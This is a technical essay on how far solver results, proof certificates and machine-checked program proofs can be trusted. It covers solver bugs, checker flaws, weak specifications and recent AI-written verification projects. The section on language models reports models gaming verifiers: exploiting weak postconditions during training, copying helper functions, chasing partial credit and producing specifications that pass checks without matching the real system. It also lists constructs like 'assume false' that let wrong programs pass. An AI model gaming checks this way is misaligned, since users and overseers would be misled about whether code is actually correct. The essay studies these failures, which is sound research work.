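SAT (Boolean satisfiability) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", such as a ∨ ¬b ("a or not b"), and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) adds statements about objects such as numbers, arrays and fixed-width binary numbers. For example, an SMT solver can determine whether x > 1 and x + y < 0 can both hold.

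When a solver answers "satisfiable", it normally returns values that anyone can check by substituting them into the formula. "Unsatisfiable" means that no assignment works, and the bare answer contains nothing to check. Confirming it by brute force would mean trying all 2ⁿ assignments of n true/false variables. Yet "unsatisfiable" is usually the answer that matters, because a solver proves a claim by finding its negation unsatisfiable. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls wrong "unsatisfiable" answers critical. When a program verifier uses a solver to check whether an error is reachable, such an answer makes the verifier accept faulty code.

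### Wrong answers from leading solvers

In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (2010), Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere fuzzed solvers, running them on many generated inputs. They found crashes, invalid satisfying assignments and wrong answers.

A fuzzer normally doesn't know the right answer to a formula it has just generated. One solution is to compare two solvers. Mansur and colleagues instead built STORM, which generates only satisfiable formulas. It takes an existing formula, picks values for the variables and works out which parts are true. It then combines these parts into new conditions, negating any that are false under the chosen values. Those values satisfy the whole result, so "unsatisfiable" must be wrong. STORM found 29 critical bugs, in three of the seven solvers tested. One was in an optional simplification step of the SMT solver Z3, which failed on these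 three conditions:

- not B
- not (not A and B)
- A

All three hold if A is true and B is false. The shorter formula "not B and A" is equivalent but did not trigger the bug.

More recent campaigns mostly find crashes. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to write formula generators and ran about ten million tests on Z3 and cvc5, another leading SMT solver. Of its 45 bug reports, 35 were about crashes, six about invalid assignments and four about solvers giving opposite answers. Developers confirmed 43 of the reports. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. In a separate 24-hour test on recent solver versions, none of the older fuzzers, including STORM and YinYang, found more than three known bugs. Another fuzzer, *ELFuzz* (2025), found five bugs in cvc5, none of which was a wrong answer.

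Solvers still give wrong answers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) asked Z3 for a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration. Philipp also found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from Boolector and Bitwuzla, two solvers for fixed-width binary numbers.

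### A proof made of clauses

A user who doesn't want to trust the solver can ask for a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check. For SAT, this is usually a list of new clauses that ends with the empty clause. The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment satisfies it. If every new clause follows from the ones before it, the original formula is unsatisfiable too.

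Consider these four clauses:

1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ b
4. ¬a ∨ ¬b

Each rules out one of the four possible assignments, so together they are unsatisfiable. A clausal proof shows this by unit propagation: when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. To test whether a new clause follows, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and propagates. If some clause ends up with only false literals, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause follows. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. The proof has two steps:

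- **Clause 5 is a.** Assume that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which leaves clause 2 with only false literals.
- **Clause 6 is the empty clause.** There is nothing to assume. Clause 5 forces a to be true, clause 3 forces b to be true, and clause 4 then has only false literals.

The proof could not have gone straight to the empty clause. None of the original clauses has just one literal, so unit propagation could not have started.

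RUP allows only clauses that follow from the formula, but solvers also use "without loss of generality" steps, which discard some solutions and keep others. Suppose the formula is a ∨ b. Adding the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b excludes the assignment in which both are true, so the clause doesn't follow from the formula. The formula remains satisfiable, for example with a false and b true.

The RAT rule (resolution asymmetric tautology) permits this step. The proof specifies one literal of the new clause, here ¬a. The checker finds every existing clause that contains the opposite literal, in this case only a ∨ b. For each one, it combines the clause's other literals with the new clause and applies the RUP test to the result. This gives ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ b, which is always true, so the step passes.

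The rule works because any solution that violates the new clause can be repaired. Making the chosen literal true satisfies the new clause. This could only break an old clause that contains the opposite literal, and the test guarantees that each of those has another true literal.

DRAT, the standard format for such proofs, adds deletion steps that mark which clauses the checker can discard. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that, with deletion, the checker never had to hold more than 0.20% of the added clauses at once for a 491 GB certificate.

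### Hints and verified checkers

A DRAT proof lists the new clauses but not the clauses that justify them, so the checker has to search for those. LRAT adds this information as hints. With a as variable 1, the two steps above become:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of literal 1, and cites clauses 1 and 2. The second adds clause 6, which has no literals, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Each 0 ends a list. The checker only has to go through the cited clauses in order, even if the proof contains millions of others.

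Checkers can also be wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used LRAT checker, accepted an empty clause even when its hints did not lead to a conflict. It therefore accepted a "proof" that (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) is unsatisfiable, although setting x₂ to true satisfies it. The DRAT checker drat-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it parsed the literal −010 as "not x₈" instead of "not x₁₀" and found a false contradiction with x₈. A malformed certificate can also be a security risk. *Keel* (2026) reports a 180-byte certificate that crashes a proof checker designed to run inside an operating system's kernel.

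An LRAT checker doesn't search, so it is small enough to verify formally. A proof in the proof assistant HOL4 shows that the checker cake_lpr accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable, and a verified compiler extends this guarantee to the machine code. The user then doesn't have to trust the solver or any program that converts its proof to LRAT, because a mistake in either can only make the check fail. The user still has to trust HOL4, the formal definition of unsatisfiability, and the computer that runs the checker.

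This assurance requires some extra time and memory. On a 58.7 GB certificate that Szeider tested, cake_lpr took 43 minutes and 12.9 GB of memory, compared with 11 minutes and 0.6 GB for lrat-check. Philipp's verified checker was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on smaller proofs, but its guarantee depends on an unverified Rust compiler.

### Certificates of 200 terabytes

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can color the positive integers red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their DRAT proof was almost 200 TB. They posted a 68 GB archive of the cases into which they had split the problem, but Szeider found the link dead in August 2026.

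He avoids storing such certificates by checking them while the solver is still writing them. He did this for the empty hexagon theorem, which says that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The certificates for its 312,418 cases totaled 174 TB, and his tool checked them all without saving any. On a sample of the cases, checking took about a quarter as much processor time as solving. But repeating the check requires solving the problem again.

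Better formats can't make every certificate short. In the worst case, certificates grow exponentially with the size of the formula unless the problem classes NP and coNP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest certificates at recent SAT competitions approach a terabyte.

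According to SAT Competition's *Output Format*, every solver in the main track must nevertheless write a proof when it answers "unsatisfiable", and the organizers provide verified checkers, including cake_lpr. One wrong answer or invalid proof disqualifies the solver. The equivalent contest for SMT solvers, SMT-COMP (2026), has a track for validating satisfying assignments but no track for checking proofs.

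### Why SMT is harder

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with separate procedures for arithmetic and other theories. The SAT solver treats "x > 0" and "x < 0" as two unrelated variables, p and q. If it makes both true, the arithmetic procedure detects the contradiction and adds the clause ¬p ∨ ¬q. RUP can't confirm this clause, because it follows from the meaning of the inequalities and not from the other clauses. The certificate therefore has to include an arithmetic justification for it.

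A list of multipliers is enough to certify that a set of linear inequalities is contradictory. For example, 2x + y ≥ 5, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2 can't all hold, because multiplying the second by 2 and adding the third gives 2x + y ≤ 4, which contradicts the first. Other theories need their own rules. A complete certificate also has to justify each step in which the solver rewrites the formula before it starts, introduces new symbols or picks particular cases of "for all" statements.

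The RAT rule is no longer safe either. Suppose the only clause is "x > 1", and the proof adds "not x > 0". The step passes because no existing clause contains "x > 0", which leaves the RAT rule nothing to test. But the new formula is unsatisfiable, even though x = 2 satisfied the original. The value of "x > 0" can't be changed to false while "x > 1" stays true, because both depend on the same x.

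Several formats are meant to cover all this. In Alethe, a proof is a sequence of assumptions and steps, and each step names its rule and ends in a clause. The usual checker, Carcara, is much smaller than a solver but is not verified, as *PICID* (2025) explains. Isabelle can rebuild Alethe proofs in its own logic, and Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues use it as an independent checker for cvc5's results. cvc5 also has its own, more comprehensive format, CPC. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that turns cvc5's proofs into Lean proofs. The tool handled about 200 proof rules but not yet those for fixed-width binary numbers or strings.

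Certificate coverage can be poor in practice. *crush* (2026), another Lean tool, relied on cvc5 for 503 conditions from program verification. For 431 of them, cvc5 returned "unsatisfiable" but failed to produce an Alethe certificate, in some cases because it can't write proofs about arrays. As a fallback, the tool takes the facts cvc5 used and searches for a new Lean proof from them. This left only 16 of the 503 without a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. Across all 754 conditions in the test, requiring such proofs lowered the success rate only from 94.0% to 91.9%, mainly because Lean could find new proofs without certificates.

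Z3's *Topics in SMT* describes a partial approach in which a RUP proof can include clauses from the theories as trusted assumptions. Philipp had AI agents extend Z3 to write fuller certificates. Where the extended Z3 can't justify a step, it writes a "hole", and a proof that depends on a hole fails. He tested this on 3,726 queries from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that relies on Z3. Verified checkers accepted a certificate for every query, and checking took about as long as Verus had taken to verify the programs. The test doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code, because the programs were his own, including the checkers themselves, and the agents designed the certificate format around what Verus needed for them. The format doesn't support strings, for example.

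### A valid proof about the wrong clauses

A certificate applies only to the clauses that the checker reads, which may not express the original problem. In Philipp's tests, the SMT solver Sundance ignored the command `pop`, which discards temporary assumptions from the input. Sundance could therefore answer "unsatisfiable" because of an assumption that no longer applied. It then wrote a valid proof for the wrong problem, and a verified LRAT checker correctly accepted it.

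Mistakes can also occur when a person or program translates mathematics into clauses. For the Pythagorean triples, let xₙ mean that n is red. Each triple needs two clauses, one to prevent three blue numbers and one to prevent three red ones:

- xₐ ∨ x_b ∨ x_c
- ¬xₐ ∨ ¬x_b ∨ ¬x_c

Suppose that a programming error leaves out c from both. The clauses then require a and b to have different colors. But 44, 117 and 240 form a triple in every pairing:

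- 44² + 117² = 125²
- 44² + 240² = 244²
- 117² + 240² = 267²

These three numbers cannot all have different colors when there are only two colors, so the faulty formula is already unsatisfiable for the numbers up to 267. A two-step proof, much like the one for a and b, shows this, and cake_lpr would accept that proof. Anyone who thought these clauses expressed the original problem would conclude that no coloring exists, although one exists for the numbers up to 7,824.

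The remedy is to prove the encoding correct as well, as Szeider does for the Ramsey number R(4,4) = 18. This means that if one colors every line between 18 points red or blue, some four points have all six lines between them in the same color, but 17 points can be colored so that no four do. Szeider wrote the statement in Lean, along with a program that produces the clauses and a proof that if they are unsatisfiable, the claim about 18 points holds. That proof would have failed if the program had dropped a literal as in the previous example. A SAT solver then refuted the clauses in 1,024 separate cases, with 85.5 GB of certificates, and a specific coloring settled the case of 17 points. A reader still has to check the Lean statement but doesn't need to read the clauses.

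An earlier formalization of the empty hexagon theorem also proved its encoding correct in Lean, but it ran the verified checker cake_lpr outside Lean and recorded the verdicts as an axiom. The checker had confirmed each certificate, but no proof connected its verdicts to the exact proposition in the axiom.

### Lean's `bv_decide`

Lean's tactic `bv_decide` builds that connection automatically for problems about fixed-width binary numbers:

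1. It negates the goal and turns it into clauses, a step known as bit-blasting. Each bit becomes a variable, and an addition becomes clauses that describe how each output bit depends on two input bits and a carry. Lean has a proof that this translation is correct.
2. An external SAT solver refutes the clauses and writes an LRAT certificate.
3. A checker written in Lean reads the certificate. Lean also has a proof that if this checker returns `true`, the clauses are unsatisfiable.

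An error in the solver therefore can't produce a false theorem. Lean still has to establish that the checker returns `true` for this certificate. The kernel can do this by following every step, but that is practical only for small certificates. An older Mathlib command, `lrat_proof`, works this way, and it ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate in Szeider's tests. `bv_decide` instead relies on compiled code and an axiom, as `native_decide` does.

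Unlike cake_lpr, this approach requires trusting an unverified compiler, but it produces a Lean theorem about exactly the clauses that the checker read, and other proofs can use that theorem. Szeider built a tool on the same checker. It needs about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker he tried.

The axioms can contradict each other even when every certificate passes, as happened in his run on the empty hexagon theorem. The version of the tool he used gave the incoming certificate the same name in every axiom. One axiom stated that this certificate refuted the first case, another that it refuted the second, and so on, but no single certificate can refute them all. Szeider therefore does not claim the theorem. The current version uses a separate name for each certificate, but applying it to this problem would mean generating all 174 TB again.

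## Assumptions and weak specifications in verified programs

Dafny and Verus are program verifiers. They use the SMT solver Z3 to check code against a specification, which formally states what the program should do. A fault in Z3 could make them accept a wrong program, but it is easier to get one accepted by adding an assumption in place of a missing proof, or by leaving part of the intended behavior out of the specification.

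### From a loop to solver queries

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof. This Dafny method, which doubles a number by repeatedly adding 2, has all three:

```
method Double(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures r == 2 * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && r == 2 * i
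    decreases n - i
  {
    r := r + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification consists of a precondition (`requires`), which every caller must guarantee, and a postcondition (`ensures`), which must hold when the method returns. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines belong to the proof and have no effect when the program runs. An invariant is a fact that holds each time execution reaches the top of the loop. Dafny can't follow the loop pass by pass, because n could be any size, so it generates conditions that cover every pass at once:

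- At the start, i and r are 0, so the invariant requires 0 ≤ n and 0 = 2 · 0. The precondition guarantees that 0 ≤ n.
- If the invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after another pass, when i has become i + 1 and r has become r + 2.
- If the invariant holds and the loop has stopped, so that i ≥ n, then r = 2n.
- Each pass makes n − i smaller, and n − i is positive whenever a pass begins, so the loop eventually stops.

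Z3 then searches for values that violate one of these conditions, and Dafny accepts the method only if Z3 shows that there are none.

After the loop, Dafny can use only what the invariant states about i and r. If the author leaves out `r == 2 * i`, Dafny can no longer prove that r = 2n, even though the program is still correct. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes such annotations as a barrier for most software developers, who have not studied the logic behind them.

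Method calls work similarly. If another method calls `Double`, Dafny checks that n ≥ 0 and then assumes that the result is 2n, without examining the body again. A false postcondition can therefore invalidate the verification of every caller.

Verus uses the same ideas for Rust programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A benchmark for vericoding* that Verus also has to deal with overflow in machine integers. A 64-bit version of `Double` would need a precondition that 2n fits into 64 bits.

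### Constructs that switch checking off

Both languages let the programmer tell the verifier to accept something without a proof. Each construct has an honest use:

| Effect | Dafny | Verus | Honest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fact at one point in the code | `assume` | `assume` | Finding the step where an unfinished proof fails |
| Accepts a lemma without proof | `{:axiom}` | `axiom` | Describing things defined outside the program |
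| Skips the body of a function but trusts its specification | `{:verify false}` | `external_body` | Saving time while working on another part |
| Trusts code that the verifier can't read | `{:extern}` | `external_body` | Calling the operating system or another library |
| Lets code run forever | `decreases *` | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Servers and other programs that should keep running |

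`assume false` is the most powerful of these, because everything after it follows from `False`. Permission to run forever looks harmless by comparison, but it can have the same effect. A postcondition restricts only the values that a method returns, so a method that never returns can't violate it. Dafny accepts this method, although no integer has a square of 2 or −1:

```
method Root(n: int) returns (r: int)
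  ensures r * r == n
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

Bursuc and colleagues class Rust's `unimplemented!()` as a bypass. It stops the program with an error, so here too the function never returns a wrong value.

A blanket ban on these constructs is often impractical outside benchmarks. Verifying a program that reads files, for example, requires assuming some description of what the operating system does. Dafny's `audit` command lists many of a program's assumptions, much as Lean's axiom report does for a theorem, but somebody still has to decide which are reasonable.

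### A sorting method that returns nothing

A program can pass without any of these constructs if its specification asks too little. Dafny accepts this as a sorting method:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the elements of b to be in order. An empty list is always in order because it has no two elements to compare. Nothing in the specification connects b to a. The missing line is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires b to contain the same elements as a, each the same number of times, in any order. With this line added, Dafny rejects the method.

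An impossible precondition is even more permissive. Since no list has a negative length, `requires |a| < 0` would let any body pass, just as contradictory hypotheses make any theorem provable. Verifying the method's callers offers some protection, because the verifier would have to prove |a| < 0 at each call and would fail. But the methods in a benchmark usually have no callers, and the verifier doesn't check calls from unverified code.

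Sometimes the postcondition merely copies the code. Suppose a method identifies leap years by checking whether the year is divisible by 4. If the postcondition requires the method to return true exactly when the year is divisible by 4, the proof is trivial, but both the code and the postcondition wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year.

A specification that computes the answer can still be good. One task in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification converts each list to an integer and requires the output's integer to equal the sum of the inputs' integers. This definition is easy to read and works differently from a program that carries digits from one place to the next, so a mistake in the program is unlikely to also appear in the specification.

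### What language models did with these routes

Developers of AI systems encountered such solutions early. *AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that repeatedly translates Dafny programs into Verus and learns from its successes. Some translations passed the verifier but were trivial or did not match the original program, so the system uses a separate critique module to filter them out.

DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs, avoids part of the problem by supplying both the code and the specification, so the model has to add only the missing annotations, such as loop invariants. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best single-model result rose from 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. Their abstract gives 96% for 2025, but this counts every program that at least one of several models verified, so it isn't comparable with the 68%.

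Their own benchmark tests "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. It was the largest of its kind in 2025, with 12,504 specifications. These are the main results:

| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

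The model returns only text for marked gaps in the task file. The harness inserts this text into the original file, which leaves the specification unchanged. A script then searches the inserted text for `assume`, `sorry` and other known bypasses before the verifier runs. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again, usually for up to five total attempts. Bursuc and colleagues also worried that a model might comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but no model did this.

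These checks can't make a specification stronger. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each combination of language and problem source, and found no cheating beyond what the script had caught. But about 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the successes, the model had solved a different task from the intended one. The share across the whole benchmark may be lower, because weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so appear more often among the successes.

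GPT-5 solved 38.0% of a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. The weaker specifications may explain part of the gap, but the tasks may also have been easier in other ways. They come with unit tests that could have exposed some trivial programs, but the reported results don't use these tests.

Bursuc and colleagues added an English description of the task to some problems, and it did not improve success on them. The score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the program, so the descriptions could have led the models to write more useful programs without changing the score.

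Training on a verifier's verdict gives a model a reason to seek out weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) found three patterns in its training logs:

- The postcondition for a problem called "Cowbell Packing" required only a nonnegative result, so a program that always returned the same number could earn the full reward.
- The specification for "Farm-area" included a helper function that computed the answer. The model could simply call it.
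- The reward gave partial credit for code that compiled but did not verify, and the model pursued that credit.

During this training, the model's outputs quickly became shorter and almost identical, which is a useful warning sign in similar experiments. Bursuc and colleagues partly remedy the "Farm-area" fault by marking the helper as "ghost", so the specification can mention it but the running program can't call it. However, a model can still read the helper's definition and copy it.

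Language models also write weak specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus. Some omitted assumptions about the input, some allowed wrong outputs, and others ruled out correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

### Testing a specification

*VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, requires specifications to be sound and complete. For a postcondition, this means that it allows no wrong output and rules out no correct one. A few known outputs are often enough to expose a violation. Here are four possible postconditions for the sorting method, tested on the input [3, 1, 3]:

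| Postcondition | [] | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| In order, same length | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| In order, same length, same set of values | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| In order, same multiset | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |

Only the last output is correct, and all four postconditions allow it, so the wrong outputs matter more in this test. They also have to be varied, because a tester who tried only the empty list would accept a postcondition that checks only length.

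Mutation testing automatically looks for wrong outputs that a specification allows. A tool makes a small change to a verified program, such as deleting a line or replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, either the change made no difference or the specification doesn't cover the difference. Replacing `<` with `<=` in a comparison between integers may not affect a sorting program's output, so a person has to check the programs that still pass. In Dafny or Verus, a rejection doesn't show that the postcondition is strong enough, because the verifier may have rejected the program only because the change broke a loop invariant.

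CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, has 161 tasks, each with a hidden reference specification. The model must write its own specification from an English description and prove that it is equivalent to the reference. An equivalence proof checks more than a few examples can, but, as with theorem statements, the reference must be correct.

A different kind of error arises when the proof is about a model of the program instead of the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to specify etcd, a distributed database, in the modeling language TLA+. etcd uses an algorithm called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In that study, specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real system.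 Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This can't prove that the two agree, but it takes little effort and can find places where they don't.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

A specification can also be good and cover only part of the software. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the compression format zlib, together with proofs. One of the main theorems concerns any data smaller than 1 GiB:

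```
decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

By this theorem, compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. By itself, the theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. It also doesn't cover compressed files from other sources, such as an attacker. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method and the checksum.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs, along with 48 hand-written files modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it.

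One fault was in Lean's runtime, which reserves n + 24 bytes of memory to store n bytes. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved only 23 bytes. It then allowed up to n bytes to be read into that space, overwriting the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file that gave this n as its compressed size could trigger the overflow. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and any program that read files in this way could be vulnerable.

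The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser used the compressed size listed in the header without checking it against the actual file size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a compressed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The bug did not contradict any theorem because none had been proved about the parser.

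The clean fuzzing result for the verified code is impressive, but it is only partly evidence of the proofs' value. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Claude credited Lean's type system with making many of these impossible. Lean code without any theorems would have had much of the same protection. The theorem is about whether decompression returns the right data.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

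In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs, written by Claude in a project with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to a library and reveals whether anything goes wrong. Claude proved that nothing goes wrong for any input up to a certain size, instead of running the tests on millions of inputs. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

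EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact limits:

- **Code:** 239 entry points from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software.
- **Inputs:** everything under 64 MB.
- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- **Program:** a single-threaded, statically linked binary for RISC-V processors.
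- **Environment:** a formal model of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.

With fuzz tests, nobody has to write a specification for each library, but most of the resulting specifications require little. A decompressor that returned the wrong data would pass unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. A program that exited immediately would also pass. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, covers much more. According to Tolmach and Klaus, it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input.

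The proofs also don't cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call. Claude verified code compiled for RISC-V processors, but most laptops and phones have other processors and run different compiled code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists threading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the remaining risks.

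Still, OpenNET reports that the work found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Where Claude had to change a library to make the proof succeed, the proof applies only to the changed version, and somebody should check that the change preserved the library's behavior.

The same project included two stronger specifications. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To test the interpreter against CPython itself, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 mismatches as known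 edge cases.

In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) announced proofs of security properties for libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a user's current keys from using them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to unmodified machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specifications. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read. The specifications and the formal description of the processor add about 26,000 lines, and a mistake in them could make the proofs irrelevant to the real software.

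## Does trust depend only on the formal statement?

The argument for trusting a machine-checked proof like libsignal's without reading it is almost 30 years old. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines receiving computer files that supposedly prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine can check whether the files contain a correct derivation in a given logic, but only a person can decide whether the derived formula means Fermat's Last Theorem.

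Pollack argues that this person has to read the formal statement, any assumptions the proof leaves open, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The person can skip the lemmas and any definitions used only in the proof, because the checker has confirmed that the proof uses them correctly.

In its short form, the thesis is that a reader of a machine-checked proof need only read the statement. It depends on five premises:

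- The logic is consistent.
- The checker implements that logic correctly.
- The statement that the reader sees is the one that the machine checked.
- Its definitions mean what the reader thinks they mean.
- It answers the question that people asked.

### The logic and the checker

The consistency of Lean's logic is probably the safest of the five premises. Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean 3 assumes standard set theory and the existence of some very large sets, and most mathematicians already rely on set theory when they accept a proof on paper. An added axiom is a more practical risk. Adams warns in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that such an axiom can contradict the rest of a theory in extremely subtle ways.

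Pollack's answer to whether the checker can be trusted is to read its code, which can be much shorter than the proofs it checks. He recalls J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, remarking that before Natarajan Shankar used it to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together. Anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the program. Now that proofs can run to a million lines, reading the checker is far less work. But the gap behind the Collatz "disproof" was in code that anyone could read.

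Pollack concedes that his approach doesn't extend to the compiler, operating system and processor that the checker depends on, since nobody trusts these because they understand them completely. Someone could try to prove the whole stack correct, but that proof would be too long to read and would need a trusted checker of its own. As a practical remedy, he suggests repeating the check on different platforms, since independent platforms are very unlikely to produce the same error.

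Shared components weaken this remedy. In the Lean forum discussion *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, Chow (2025) pointed out that an auditor might use the same version of the arithmetic library GMP as the original proof did. Nine months later, Lean's developers began to require a newer GMP because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

### A true theorem that looks false

A kernel works on formulas as data structures, but people read them as text. Pollack notes that discussions of trustworthy kernels often overlook the step between the two. Adams has an example from the proof assistant HOL Light, which displays this as a theorem:

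```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

In HOL Light, `?` means "there is" and `!` means "for all", so the line appears to mean that some number x equals every number. The kernel accepted only the harmless statement that some number x equals v, where v is a variable. Adams had named this variable `!y. y`, and HOL Light printed the name without marking it as one. The same mismatch between the printed statement and the accepted one could make a useless theorem look important.

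Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) named this kind of fault after Pollack. In a mailing-list discussion, Kubota, who developed the R0 checker, quotes the definition that a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. HOL Light fails this test on the example because it would read the printed line as the false claim.

Adams replied that passing the test is not enough. A system could print "true" as "false" and read "false" as "true", and every formula would come through the round trip unchanged. The display also has to be faithful, meaning that it shows what the formula really is. In another discussion, Kubota agreed that a kernel should be sound even when the user is malicious, but thought that probably only less interactive systems could protect the display to the same degree.

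Two methods avoid relying on a display that the proof's author may have changed. Adams would move the proof into a trusted system and inspect what that system holds at the end, so the auditor relies on how the trusted system prints statements but not on how it reads the original files. The check in comparator depends instead on how Lean elaborates the reader's own statement, not on how Lean prints the finished theorem. Neither method helps a reader who misunderstands standard notation, such as Mathlib's nested suprema.

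### How much there is to read

The Kepler conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. The mathematician Thomas Hales and his team finished a formal proof, called Flyspeck, in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work. In words, the formal statement is:

- For every packing V of spheres with radius 1, there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the spheres have their centers in the ball of radius r around the origin.

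The statement doesn't mention density, so the reader has to connect the two versions. Let N be the number of centers in the ball. Each sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4πr³/3, so the spheres fill about N/r³ of the ball. Dividing the formal inequality by r³ gives

N/r³ ≤ π/√18 + c/r

As r grows, c/r shrinks to 0 and leaves the bound in the conjecture.

The definitions need checking next. `packing` means that any two different centers are at least 2 apart, which is right for spheres of radius 1. Adams lists several more definitions to check, including `ball`, `dist` and `CARD`, the number of elements in a set. `CARD` might return a junk value for an infinite set, but that makes no difference here because a ball has room for only finitely many points that are at least 2 apart.

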